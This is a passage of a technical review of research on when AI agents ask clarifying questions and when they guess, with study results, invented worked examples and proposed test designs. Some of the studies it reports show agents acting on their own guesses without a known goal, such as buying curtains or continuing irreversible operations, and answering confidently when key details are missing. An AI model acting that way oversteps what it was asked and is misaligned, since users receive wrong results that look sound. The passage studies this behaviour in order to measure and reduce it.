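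The ambiguous questions fit less well. Even with the passages, the models got 45% of them wrong. By the rule for when to ask, answering with that error rate makes sense only if being asked a question is at least 45% as bad for the user as getting a wrong answer. A passage about the different versions of *Annie* can't show which one the user has in mind and, if anything, should make the ambiguity easier to see. Yet in the judgment task, the passages mainly helped models recognize clear questions. They did not help overall with ambiguous ones, and some models got worse. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treated relevant text as a sign that the question was answerable.

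Su and Cardie suggest that training taught the models to prefer answering to asking, which would fit the suppressed-asking explanation, but their experiment doesn't test this. The same models answered with and without passages, so training can't explain the difference between the two conditions, although it might explain why questions were so rare in both. Similarly, Ning and colleagues found that a longer history about a person made a phone agent ask less, even about details the history didn't contain. In both studies, the extra context seems to have supplied some real answers but also raised the models' confidence more than it justified.

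### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they respond, and that reasoning may mention missing information that the final response ignores. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the written reasoning to measure two rates separately. The first is how often the reasoning recognizes that information is missing, as judged by a language model that the researchers validated against human judgments. The second is how often the model then declines to answer, which is the nearest equivalent to asking when no user is available.

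Before any extra training, the models the researchers tested did well on complete questions but declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of the incomplete ones. The researchers then gave two of the models what they call plain reinforcement learning. The name could mislead, because this training included questions with missing premises, unlike the ordinary training on complete tasks that lowered a similar score in the experiment by Tong and colleagues.

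The training raised both rates for both models, but the gap between them remained.

| Share of incomplete questions | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined before training | 21.1% | 18.6% |
| Declined after training | 63.6% | 52.7% |
| Noticed the problem after training | 77.8% | 64.7% |
| Noticed it but answered anyway, after training | at least 14.2% | at least 12.0% |
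| Didn't notice and answered, after training | at most 22.2% | at most 35.3% |

The last two rows follow from the others. They are limits because a model might occasionally decline without having mentioned what was missing. If that never happened, 61% of the first model's remaining failures and 75% of the second's came from not noticing the problem, and the rest came after the model had noticed it. In that case, a change that only made models act on what they notice would leave most of the failures in place. Gu and colleagues tried to improve both noticing and acting by training models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The trained models almost always declined once they had noticed a problem.

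Measuring the same two rates before and after the agent starts asking fewer questions would show whether it notices fewer unfillable gaps, or notices just as many but asks about fewer of them.

### What research agents overlook

Wen and colleagues applied a similar method to their three deep research agents: DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two fairly small models trained for this work, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. The instructions didn't warn the agents that a query might be incomplete. Based on the agent's reasoning and final response, a language model labeled each run "Ask" if the agent asked for clarification, "Assume" if it stated an assumption and went ahead, or "Unaware" if it showed no sign of noticing a gap.

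The labels matched human labels very closely on a sample of 192 runs. The table shows results on two of the three sets of research questions, after the researchers removed every key detail they could from each query.

| Agent | Questions | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
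| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

"Unaware" was the most common label in almost every setting. The exceptions were DR Tulu's runs on DeepResearch Bench when everything was missing or when generic words replaced technical terms. In those runs, stated assumptions ("Assume") were slightly more common. The researchers labeled only responses to incomplete queries. Agents may also state assumptions when a query is complete, so in some "Assume" runs the agent may not have noticed a gap.

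The agents' failure to notice missing details mattered more for some kinds of detail than for others. On DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu's average score was 0.457 with complete queries. It fell to 0.441 when the researchers removed the user's preferences, such as the format of the answer or the criteria for a comparison, to 0.407 when they removed limits on scope, and to 0.358 when they removed precise technical terms. The other agents' scores followed the same order on this benchmark. Preferences may matter more than this suggests on ResearchQA, where average scores were about 0.08 to 0.11 lower without them, but only 27 queries there stated any.

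An agent can often satisfy an unstated preference by inferring from convention what a sensible report looks like, but it can't infer a missing scope this way. When the mention of surgery was removed from one query about treating bleeding after tonsil surgery, DR Tulu's answer shifted toward bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

The agents were also least likely to notice missing scope. In all nine combinations of agent and question set, "Unaware" was more common when scope was missing than when a technical term was. A query without its time limit or place still reads as a complete question about a broader topic, whereas "a fungus" in place of a species name looks odd in a precise scientific question and gives the agent a clue that something is missing. This seems to conflict with LHAW, where deleting information may have made gaps easier to notice than vague wording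 did. The effect of deletion probably depends on whether it leaves the text visibly incomplete. Removing a file name from an instruction often does, but removing "since 2020" from a research question usually doesn't.

Users would have had trouble spotting the problem from the finished reports. Even when scores fell sharply, the researchers found no significant fall in how well the cited documents supported the agents' claims. A reader could therefore check every citation and find no errors, even if the report answered the wrong question.

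### Why noticing can look harmful

In tests by Wen and colleagues, answers that stated assumptions usually lost more quality than answers that didn't. They attribute this to agents noticing severe gaps and missing mild ones, which would produce the same pattern even if noticing a gap had no effect on the answer.

Suppose 80 queries have mild gaps that cost 10 points each and 20 have severe gaps that cost 50. The agent notices 8 of the mild gaps and 10 of the severe ones, and its answers are no better or worse for it. The average loss is then

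$$\frac{8 \times 10 + 10 \times 50}{18} \approx 32 \text{ points when it notices}, \qquad \frac{72 \times 10 + 10 \times 50}{82} \approx 15 \text{ points when it doesn't}$$

An agent can notice a severe gap in a question and still answer poorly, as one of the researchers' examples shows. In a question about nets that trap prey, "a fungus" replaced a species name. DR Tulu explained how it was interpreting the phrase and discussed two possible systems, but its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25 because the user had wanted to know about a single species.

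A fairer test would run the same incomplete query many times and compare the runs in which the agent noticed the gap with those in which it didn't. The gap would then be equally severe in both groups. Until someone does this, the lower scores are a poor reason to discourage agents from stating assumptions.

### Agents that barely use the instruction

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent is trying to do what the user asked. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that an agent asks nothing because it is mostly continuing whatever its surroundings suggest and making little use of the instruction.

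The researchers took 400 moments from the middle of simulated household chores, science experiments and shopping trips, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They left everything else unchanged, including the record of earlier actions. The prompt explicitly allowed the model to ask the user a question, but GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking for the task in 81.3% of its responses in the household setting, 36.7% in the science setting and 94.6% in the shopping setting. The other four models acted at least as often as GPT-5.6-Sol in the science setting, and nearly always in the shopping setting.

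How often a model acted depended heavily on how obvious the next step was. GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time when the household record made the next step obvious, such as putting down an object the agent had just carried to a shelf. It acted 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or destination.

Some models acted after writing that they didn't know the goal. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 920 of its 960 shopping actions, and another model judged that every one of those actions depended on the missing goal. In one shopping run, Qwen3.5-Plus acknowledged that it had no stated goal but treated its own earlier selection of grey curtains as evidence of what the user wanted. It reasoned that there would otherwise have been no reason to select grey, and bought the curtains.

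GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the missing goal in fewer than 3% of its actions. But its written analysis had a median length of only 106 characters, and Liu and colleagues point out that such text can't show what a model was privately aware of.

Acting when the goal is missing can be reasonable. The earlier actions came from runs with a real task, so they contain clues about it, and some next steps would suit almost any goal. Of the household actions in which Qwen3-8B acknowledged that the goal was missing, only 48.3% depended on the goal. Buying the curtains or continuing an operation that can't be undone is harder to defend.

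The researchers then tested whether training makes models use the task description less. They trained seven models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to imitate recorded runs that had complete task descriptions. As training went on, the models' attention to the task description generally fell, while their attention to the current situation rose. This is weak evidence that they used the description less, because a model can carry information about the task in other parts of its input. So the researchers also swapped in a new task description that made the recorded action wrong. If the recorded agent had selected blue and the new description called for red, a model that used the description should no longer select blue. In most settings, models repeated the old action more often the longer they had trained.

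Having the model restate its task first didn't solve the problem. One model correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the one small model tested, and adding a training penalty partly reversed the trend for imitation. A model trained on recorded runs can predict the next action from the situation alone, so it may gain little from checking the task.

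An agent that doesn't need a goal to keep going has no reason to ask a clarifying question. It could therefore ask fewer questions without getting better at inferring intent or deliberately weighing asking against guessing.

Other evidence suggests that agents do respond to what users tell them when it bears directly on the next decision. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested requests in which the user claims that nothing depends on a certain record, while the agent's own search may turn up something that does. The 27 agents that reliably acted when the claim was true went ahead in under a third of runs when it was false, compared with about two thirds when the user made no claim. They appear to have checked the user's words against the record. So insensitivity to the instruction isn't a general trait of agents, and it may be a danger mainly in the middle of a task, when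 the next step looks obvious.

In the staging example, changing the branch named in last week's message won't catch an agent that reads the message but ignores the request, because such an agent deletes whichever branch the message mentions. The tester should also keep the files the same and change the instruction, for example to "rename the old staging branch" or "delete the newest staging branch". A third version can replace the instruction with meaningless text. An agent that infers what the user wants should act differently in the first two cases and ask in the third. If an agent deletes the retired branch all three times, its earlier success came from the files and not from understanding the request.

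### Whether users catch a stated assumption

A stated assumption protects the user only if they see it, recognize that it is wrong and can still do something about it.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, 2026) describes Sidecar, a panel beside the main chat that shows assumptions while the agent is still working. A second model follows the agent's run and lists choices the user's request didn't specify, such as a formula for how many dishes a potluck needs. Sixteen employees of a technology company each did two tasks, one with the panel and one without. Half made small web applications and the other half made short videos.

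Six participants found decisions they didn't want before the agent had finished. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realized they wanted something else and stepped in. Without the panel, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared. Others said the list showed them choices they had failed to specify.

It also took more effort, with the median rating for mental demand rising from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Some of the choices didn't interest the person who saw them. For example, a designer who doesn't write code got notes about an algorithm when she would rather have known where the agent got its spacing and fonts.

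These results are encouraging but self-reported. The researchers didn't plant wrong assumptions and count how many people caught, so the study can't provide a catch rate. In this design, a second model looks for the main agent's assumptions, so the main agent doesn't have to notice them itself. That could help with the many "Unaware" runs of research agents, although the second model may miss some assumptions too.

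An agent should state its assumptions in the final message, or before acting if the action is hard to reverse. The engineers interviewed for *Useful but Unwieldy* (2026) mostly skipped a coding agent's visible reasoning and went back to it only after they had spotted an error in the result. An assumption stated only in the reasoning would therefore reach them too late.

Giving people more to look at doesn't guarantee they'll find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a better display of an agent's actions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from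 task to task even though their success at finding defects varied a lot.

Clarifying questions can also make users less watchful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) planted errors in a model's responses and compared people who had answered clarifying questions with people who hadn't. The group without questions identified the planted error in 38% of the faulty responses and the group with questions in 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. A clearer difference appeared within the group with questions, who reported 23% of the errors related to something the model had asked about and 37% of the others. People may assume that the model got something right once they have answered a question about it.

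The asking rule shows how much a stated assumption is worth. Suppose the user catches a share $s$ of the wrong assumptions that the agent states, and can undo those at no cost. The expected loss from acting falls to $(1-p)(1-s)L$, and the best asking threshold becomes

$$1 - \frac{c}{(1-s)L}$$

In the staging example, a catch rate of 38% would lower the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.84. The catch rate might be higher if the agent states its assumption clearly, because the user then knows where to look. But if the agent reports its assumption only after deleting a branch that nobody can restore, $s$ is zero and the threshold stays at 0.9.

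## Measuring what an answer from the user would have changed

If an agent has correctly worked out what the user wants, hearing it from the user should make little difference. Testers can therefore estimate how much an agent was missing by giving it the user's answers and measuring how much its results improve.

### Three versions of the same task

The tester runs each task in three ways:

1. The agent gets the incomplete request and can't ask anything.
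2. The agent gets the incomplete request and has to ask. A user who knows the full request, usually a simulated one, replies.
3. The agent gets the full request.

The table shows invented success rates for an older agent and two possible successors.

| Agent | Incomplete request | Incomplete request with answers | Full request | Incomplete ÷ full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | 54% | 60% | 0.50 |
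| Newer, with better inference | 60% | 67% | 70% | 0.86 |
| Newer, with the same inference | 35% | 63% | 70% | 0.50 |

A ratio near 1 means the agent did almost as well without the missing details. Both newer agents are more capable in general, so all their scores are higher than the older agent's, but only the one with better inference has a higher ratio. If that agent also asks fewer questions, this is consistent with the benign explanation that it infers intent better. If an agent asks fewer questions but its ratio stayed at 0.50, it still needs answers as much as before.

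Under the rule for when to ask, asking on every task is worthwhile when answers raise the success rate by more than $c/L$, which is 10 percentage points with the values of $c$ and $L$ from the staging example. Answers raise it by 7 points for the agent with better inference and by 28 for the other newer agent, so asking on every task would be worthwhile only for the second. These are averages, so the agent with better inference may still have some tasks on which it should ask.

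If the second version falls short of the third, the agent failed to get some of the information or failed to use it. It may have asked about the wrong thing, the user may not have known the answer, or the agent may have ignored the reply.

The comparison works only if the agent asks questions in the second version. If it is allowed to ask but never does, its score won't change and the user's answers will look useless. The ratio could also be high without any inference, either because the missing details didn't matter or because the model saw the solution during training.

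### Coding issues with the details taken out

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Ambig-SWE* on 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from real software projects. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had judged to contain enough information. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary meant to be too vague to solve.

In the version with answers, the agent was told that details were missing and that it had to ask for them, in at most three exchanges. GPT-4o played the user and had the full issue and the names of the files that needed changing. If a question went beyond these, GPT-4o replied that it didn't have the information.

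All six models, which date from 2024 and 2025, solved significantly more issues with answers than without, by up to 74%. They solved significantly more still with the full request. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-request score and Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers also separated out the issues on which the agent asked where to make the change. An agent can recover missing file locations by searching the code.

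| Model | Solved with answers, all issues | Solved when it didn't learn file locations | Solved when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 62% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | about 55% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 40% | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | about 28% | 24.8% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | about 7% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

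The experiment probably exaggerates how much answers help with ordinary requests. On average, the summaries kept only about 18% of the words in the full issue and left out code and error messages that people often include even in poor reports. The full requests also came with later developer discussion, which the person who reported the problem might not have known about.

### Do stronger models gain less because of training?

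Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the relative gain from users' answers shrinks as models become more capable. They suggest that current training prepares models poorly to use what the user tells them.

A smaller relative gain from answers is weak evidence that a model uses them less well, because the gain also shrinks when the model does better without them. Suppose answers close half the gap between two models' scores without answers and their scores when given the full request. One model goes from 20% to 40% with a full-request score of 60%, so its success rate doubles. The other goes from 50% to 60% with a full-request score of 70%, so its success rate rises by a fifth. The second model uses answers just as well as the first but needs them less.

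The paper also reports two incompatible results for Sonnet 4. The 89% figure fits the table above and implies a full-request score of about 69%. But a later passage gives Sonnet 4's success rate with answers as 41.8%, which would be about 60% of that score rather than 89%.

The reported significance test is consistent with the lower figure. Its p-value for the difference between answers and the full request is $9 \times 10^{-29}$. Even if every issue whose result changed had changed in the same direction, a p-value that small would require about 93 such issues, because $2^{-93} \approx 10^{-28}$. Out of 500 issues, that is a difference of about 19 percentage points, while the 89% figure implies about 8. But the main text and the breakdown by file location both give the higher figure, so it is probably the more recent one. If so, Sonnet 4 used answers better than any of the older models did,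 and there is little shortfall for training to explain.

There is some direct evidence that stronger models recover more missing information by themselves. When Sonnet 4 couldn't ask, it searched the code extensively and tried several solutions. Learning the file locations was associated with a gain of 22 points for Sonnet 3.5 but only 6 for Sonnet 4, as we would expect if the newer model could find the files anyway. This comparison is rough, because each model asked about locations on only about 45 to 60 issues and may have chosen the harder ones.

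Exploring the code first also reduced the number of questions. The two Sonnet models often did this, then asked only about what they couldn't find. Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0, yet both gained similar amounts of new information by the researchers' measure, which compares numerical representations of what the agent knew before and after asking.

Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps from memory. One summary mentioned a problem with how a program interpreted two-digit years but didn't give the correct rule. The model recalled several technical standards, assumed the existing cutoff year was wrong, and wrote a fix that passed. This could be good inference from convention, but the issues and their solutions are public, and the researchers acknowledge that some models may have seen them in training.

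Qwen 3 Coder also provides the best evidence for suppressed asking. It skipped its chance to ask so consistently that the researchers had to add a separate step in which it could write only questions. When the user told it where a file was, it often searched for the file anyway, as if following a fixed routine for this kind of test. By the same reasoning as for Sonnet 4, its reported test result implies that it solved at least 54 more issues with the user's answers than without them, a gain of 11 percentage points. Since the answers helped that much, it wasn't staying silent because it already knew what the user wanted. However, the researchers didn't test an earlier version of Qwen 3 Coder, so it may never have had a habit of asking.

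### Which models asked when they could choose

In a separate experiment, the agents received either a full issue or a summary and could decide whether to ask questions. The instructions encouraged questions to three different degrees. Each cell in the table gives the share of summaries on which the agent asked, followed by the share of full issues on which it asked.

| Model | Told to ask if anything was unclear | Told to check carefully for missing details | Told that success depended on having all the details |
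|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries with the mildest instruction and 18% with the strongest. It also asked about fewer full issues with the strongest instruction, so it became more selective. Llama asked about full issues as readily as summaries, so its high question rate is not evidence that it detected missing information.

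With the mildest instruction, the newer Sonnet model asked about three times as often as the older one, but with the other two instructions it asked less often. A tester who used only one wording could therefore have reported either a rise or a fall.

The researchers count every summary without a question as a miss, which is too strict in two ways. They looked for questions only in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code before asking could count as silent. The agent could also solve some of the issues without asking. To find the harmful misses, a tester would have to check whether answers from the user improve the result on the issues where the agent stayed silent.

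### Estimating the gain from questions that nobody answered

AM-Bench, the test of five models from mid-2026, links questions to results within each run. Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of its 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Each of the 20 pairings of model and harness attempted every version three times, for a total of $48 \times 7 \times 20 \times 3 = 20{,}160$ runs.

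Because nobody replied to the agents' questions, the researchers estimated what a reply would have been worth. For each run, let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, let $J$ be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $F$ be the same agent's average success on the complete version of the task. The estimated gain is

$$g = E[\,C\,(F - J)\,]$$

The estimate treats each run with a question as if the agent had received the full request from the start, and it counts no gain from the other runs. When constraints were missing, for example, agents asked in 4.9% of runs. None of those runs succeeded, but the same agents succeeded on 64.8% of the matching tasks with full requests, so the estimated gain is $0.049 \times 0.648$, or 3.2 percentage points.

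Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs on complete tasks. The last column of the table below shows how often the agent asked, counting only the failures that full information would have fixed.

| Problem with the request | Asked | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies | Fixable failures in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% | 12.7% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% | 37.0% |
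| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% | 13.2% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7.0% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

These agents' success rate on incomplete requests was at most 0.44 times their rate on complete ones, so they were far from knowing what the user wanted. Yet they asked in only a minority of the cases where information would have helped. Even when the request contained no goal, they asked in less than a third of runs. In one such task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file. The version without a goal includes the file's name and some restrictions, but no instruction to produce anything.

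The estimated gains are probably too high for the runs in which agents asked, because they assume that a reply supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as it would have with the full request. Ambig-SWE found that even the best model did worse than it did with the full request, and the simulated clients in SWE-Clar had disclosed only about a third to a half of the hidden requirements by the time agents stopped asking. The formula also counts any rule the agent broke before asking as unbroken.

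Unanswered questions also made agents look worse. When goals were missing, agents succeeded in 4.8% of the runs where they asked a question, compared with about 16% of the runs where they didn't. But this doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna dropped to fourth and fifth on the incomplete tasks, because the order of the five models stayed the same when the researchers credited every agent for its questions.

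### Constraints that nobody could have inferred

When the request left out constraints (the bottom row of the table), agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with the full request, but they broke a hidden rule every time.

But some of those rules were impossible to infer. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The full request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private information and aren't needed. The version with missing constraints omits the warnings. Its request tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and one tool offers the complete validation packet for the task. Opening the packet still counts as a violation in the scoring.

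An agent could have passed by leaving the material alone, but it had no reason to think the user wanted this and little reason to ask. The instructions for constructing the tasks allowed such invitations, so other tasks may have the same problem. The 0% success rate is therefore poor evidence that agents infer intent badly or that training has suppressed their questions. The versions with missing goals are better evidence, because the agent could see that the goal was missing.

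The people who check a test's gaps beforehand can catch this problem by also judging whether a forbidden action looks permitted. If it does, the test should count the action as following the request.

### Do the questions target facts that matter?

Answers help only if the agent asks about the right things. Ask2Decide, the test from *From Questions to Decisions*, measures whether it does with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and some records. A simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records, such as that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 today.

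For each hidden fact, optimization software calculates how much the agent risks by not knowing it. A plan's loss $\ell$ is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a fact is

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell(x \mid \text{the fact doesn't hold}),\ \ell(x \mid \text{the fact holds})\}$$

where $x$ ranges over all possible plans. This is the largest loss that the safest plan could still suffer. If one plan is best either way, $\Delta$ is zero. The earlier formula for the value of information averages over the possible answers, whereas this one considers the worst case, so the agent doesn't need to know how likely each fact is.

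A fact can affect the result without affecting the decision. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best recipe. The true price of maltose does change the recipe, so only the maltose price is worth asking about.

Many of the facts that matter are similar to others that don't matter. For example, vehicle 2 also has an earlier return time, but the best plan already returns it by then. An agent that has thought about its plan should ask about vehicle 1 more often than about vehicle 2.

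| Model | Questions per task | Loss with all facts given | Loss when it had to ask | Learned facts that matter | Learned look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 3% | 0% |

The models could plan well when they had the facts, but they were poor at finding out which facts they needed. The three models that regularly asked questions learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than the look-alikes. On the 17 largest tasks for which the software could find the best plan, that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on those tasks and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the look-alikes.

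An agent that chooses its questions this badly could ask fewer of them and get almost the same results, even if it had learned nothing new about what users want. The three-way comparison would show this, because the score with answers would remain far below the score with the full request.

The test shows little about inference, because its designers chose facts that no record contains. The operator also answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" yields no information. A real dispatcher might well mention vehicle 1 in reply.

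The researchers compared simulated operators with real people in 79 sessions with 19 participants. In 43% of their replies after a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The main results come from a simulated operator adjusted to behave more like the participants. Many other tests use ordinary simulated users, so they may overstate how easily an agent can recover from a mistake by talking to the user. Simulated users don't make everything easier, though. The first plan was unworkable in 48% of sessions with the ordinary simulated user, compared with 33% of sessions with people.

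Testers should also score the first attempt separately. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans up to twice. A rejection gives the agent information it didn't ask for. In the staging example, the rejection would come after the branch was gone.

### Getting the same benefit from fewer questions

An agent can ask fewer questions by choosing them better, even if its intent inference and its threshold for asking stay the same. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, only to write questions about incomplete coding issues. A separate coding agent received the replies and attempted the fix. The coding agent was the same throughout, so any difference in results had to come from the questions.

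| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

The success rate on incomplete issues is 0.54 times the rate on full issues, and CLARITI's questions raise that ratio to 0.88. CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 and succeeded on three more of the 250 issues, a difference that could easily be chance.

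To decide what to reward, the researchers first used 700 incomplete issues to estimate how strongly each type of information was associated with success. Error details, such as the message a program printed when it crashed, had the strongest association, although the ranking was statistically uncertain. The reward then combined four scores with equal weight, so CLARITI earned more for questions that the issue hadn't already answered, that differed from one another and from its questions about other issues, that the user could answer, and that concerned the more useful types of information.

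As a result, 26% of CLARITI's questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. CLARITI asked about 0.8 such questions per issue and GPT-5 about 0.5, so CLARITI asked more of the questions that seemed to help most while asking fewer overall. On one issue, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI asked no questions, which was the better choice even though the gaps remained.

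The researchers also trained a version without the score for useful information, which reduced the share of issues solved to 32.0%, and one without the score for answerable questions, which reduced it to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the coding agent's input. But GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable about as rarely, and the agent solved 29.6% of the issues with their help, so something else about the second version's questions must have contributed.

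CLARITI had to ask its questions before anyone had looked at the code, and its training didn't penalize questions whose answers were in the code. An agent that searched the code first might need fewer than three questions per issue. The simulated user could answer only from the original report, so a question counted as unanswerable if the report didn't contain the answer, even if a real user would have known it.

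## Tracing a fall in questions to its cause

Suppose a company's coding agent asked a clarifying question on 40% of tasks last year and asks on 15% now. Since then, the company has switched to a newer model, updated the harness and rewritten the instructions, and its developers have changed what they ask the agent to do. Before testing whether the newer model infers intent better, the company needs to know how much of the fall came from the model.

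### Ruling out other causes

Running each model in each harness separates their effects. These are invented question rates on one set of tasks:

| | Older harness | Newer harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 25% |
| Newer model | 30% | 15% |

Changing the model lowers the rate by 10 points in either harness, and changing the harness lowers it by 15 points with either model, so the model accounts for 10 of the 25 points. Real effects may not add up this neatly. For example, a model trained with a dedicated question tool may ask less in a harness that lacks one. The tester should therefore report the model's effect separately for each harness.

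The instructions need the same treatment, because changing them can reverse which model asks more often. In Ambig-SWE, the newer of two Claude Sonnet models asked more often than the older one under one instruction and less often under two others.

A change in the mix of tasks can also lower the question rate, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model asks about 60% of vague requests and 10% of complete ones. If half of all requests are vague, its question rate is 35%. If users learn to write clearer requests and only a fifth are vague, the rate falls to 20%.

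Users also change how closely they supervise an agent. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. The agent may have less reason to ask when nobody is there to reply.

To keep tasks and habits fixed, the tester can replay the same saved requests to both models, with the files as they were at the time and the same simulated user. This requires access to the exact version of the older model that people used.

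### Making both models guess

If the newer model still asks less, the next step is to make both models guess on the tasks where only the older one asks, and compare how often each guesses correctly. This design is a proposal, and each study discussed below covers only part of it.

The table shows how to read the possible results on 30 such tasks, using the threshold of 90% from the staging example.

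| Older model right | Newer model right | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 28 or 29 of 30 | Inference improved enough to make the questions unnecessary |
| 24 of 30 | 26 of 30 | Inference improved, but at 87% the newer model should still ask |
| 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 | The threshold fell, or the newer model became overconfident |
| 24 of 30 | 20 of 30 | Inference got worse, and the newer model guesses anyway |
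| 28 of 30 | 28 of 30 | The older model asked needlessly |

When both models get 24 right, the newer model's stated confidence can help explain why it didn't ask. If it reports a 95% chance of being right, it is overconfident. If it reports 80% and acts anyway, its confidence threshold for acting is too low for this user.

Comparing models only on tasks where the older one asked and the newer one didn't can make the newer model look better than it is. Suppose two equally capable models each independently find the decisive clue on about half of 120 tasks, and ask whenever they miss it. On about 30 tasks, only the newer model finds the clue. If both models have to guess on those tasks, the newer one will be right on nearly all of them and the older one might be right on half, which looks like a large improvement. But the older model has the same advantage on about 30 other tasks, where only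 it finds the clue. The tester should therefore make both models guess on every task, including those where only the newer one asked, and check whether the newer model is still more accurate.

### When both explanations are partly true

A total can hide two different changes. Suppose the newer model gets 27 of the 30 tasks right, which is exactly 90%. It seems to be asking about the right amount. But suppose the tester had also sorted the tasks by whether the agent could find the answer in the files:

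| Where the answer is | Tasks | Older model right | Newer model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the files | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Known only to the user | 10 | 7 | 7 |

Better inference made questions unnecessary on the 20 tasks with answers in the files. On the other 10, the newer model guesses no better than the older one and is wrong 30% of the time, so it should still ask. The user therefore still needed a third of the questions that the newer model stopped asking.

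Given this split, training the newer model to recognize when the files don't contain the answer would be more useful than lowering its confidence in general. Lower confidence would bring back questions on all 30 tasks, including 20 that the model can now do without help.

### Why 30 tasks are too few

Because both models attempt the same tasks, the evidence comes from the tasks that only one of them gets right. If the older model gets 24 right and the newer one 28, the clearest possible result is that the newer model succeeds on four tasks where the older one fails, and never the other way round. Two equally good models would produce such a one-sided split in one direction or the other with probability

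$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 12.5\%$$

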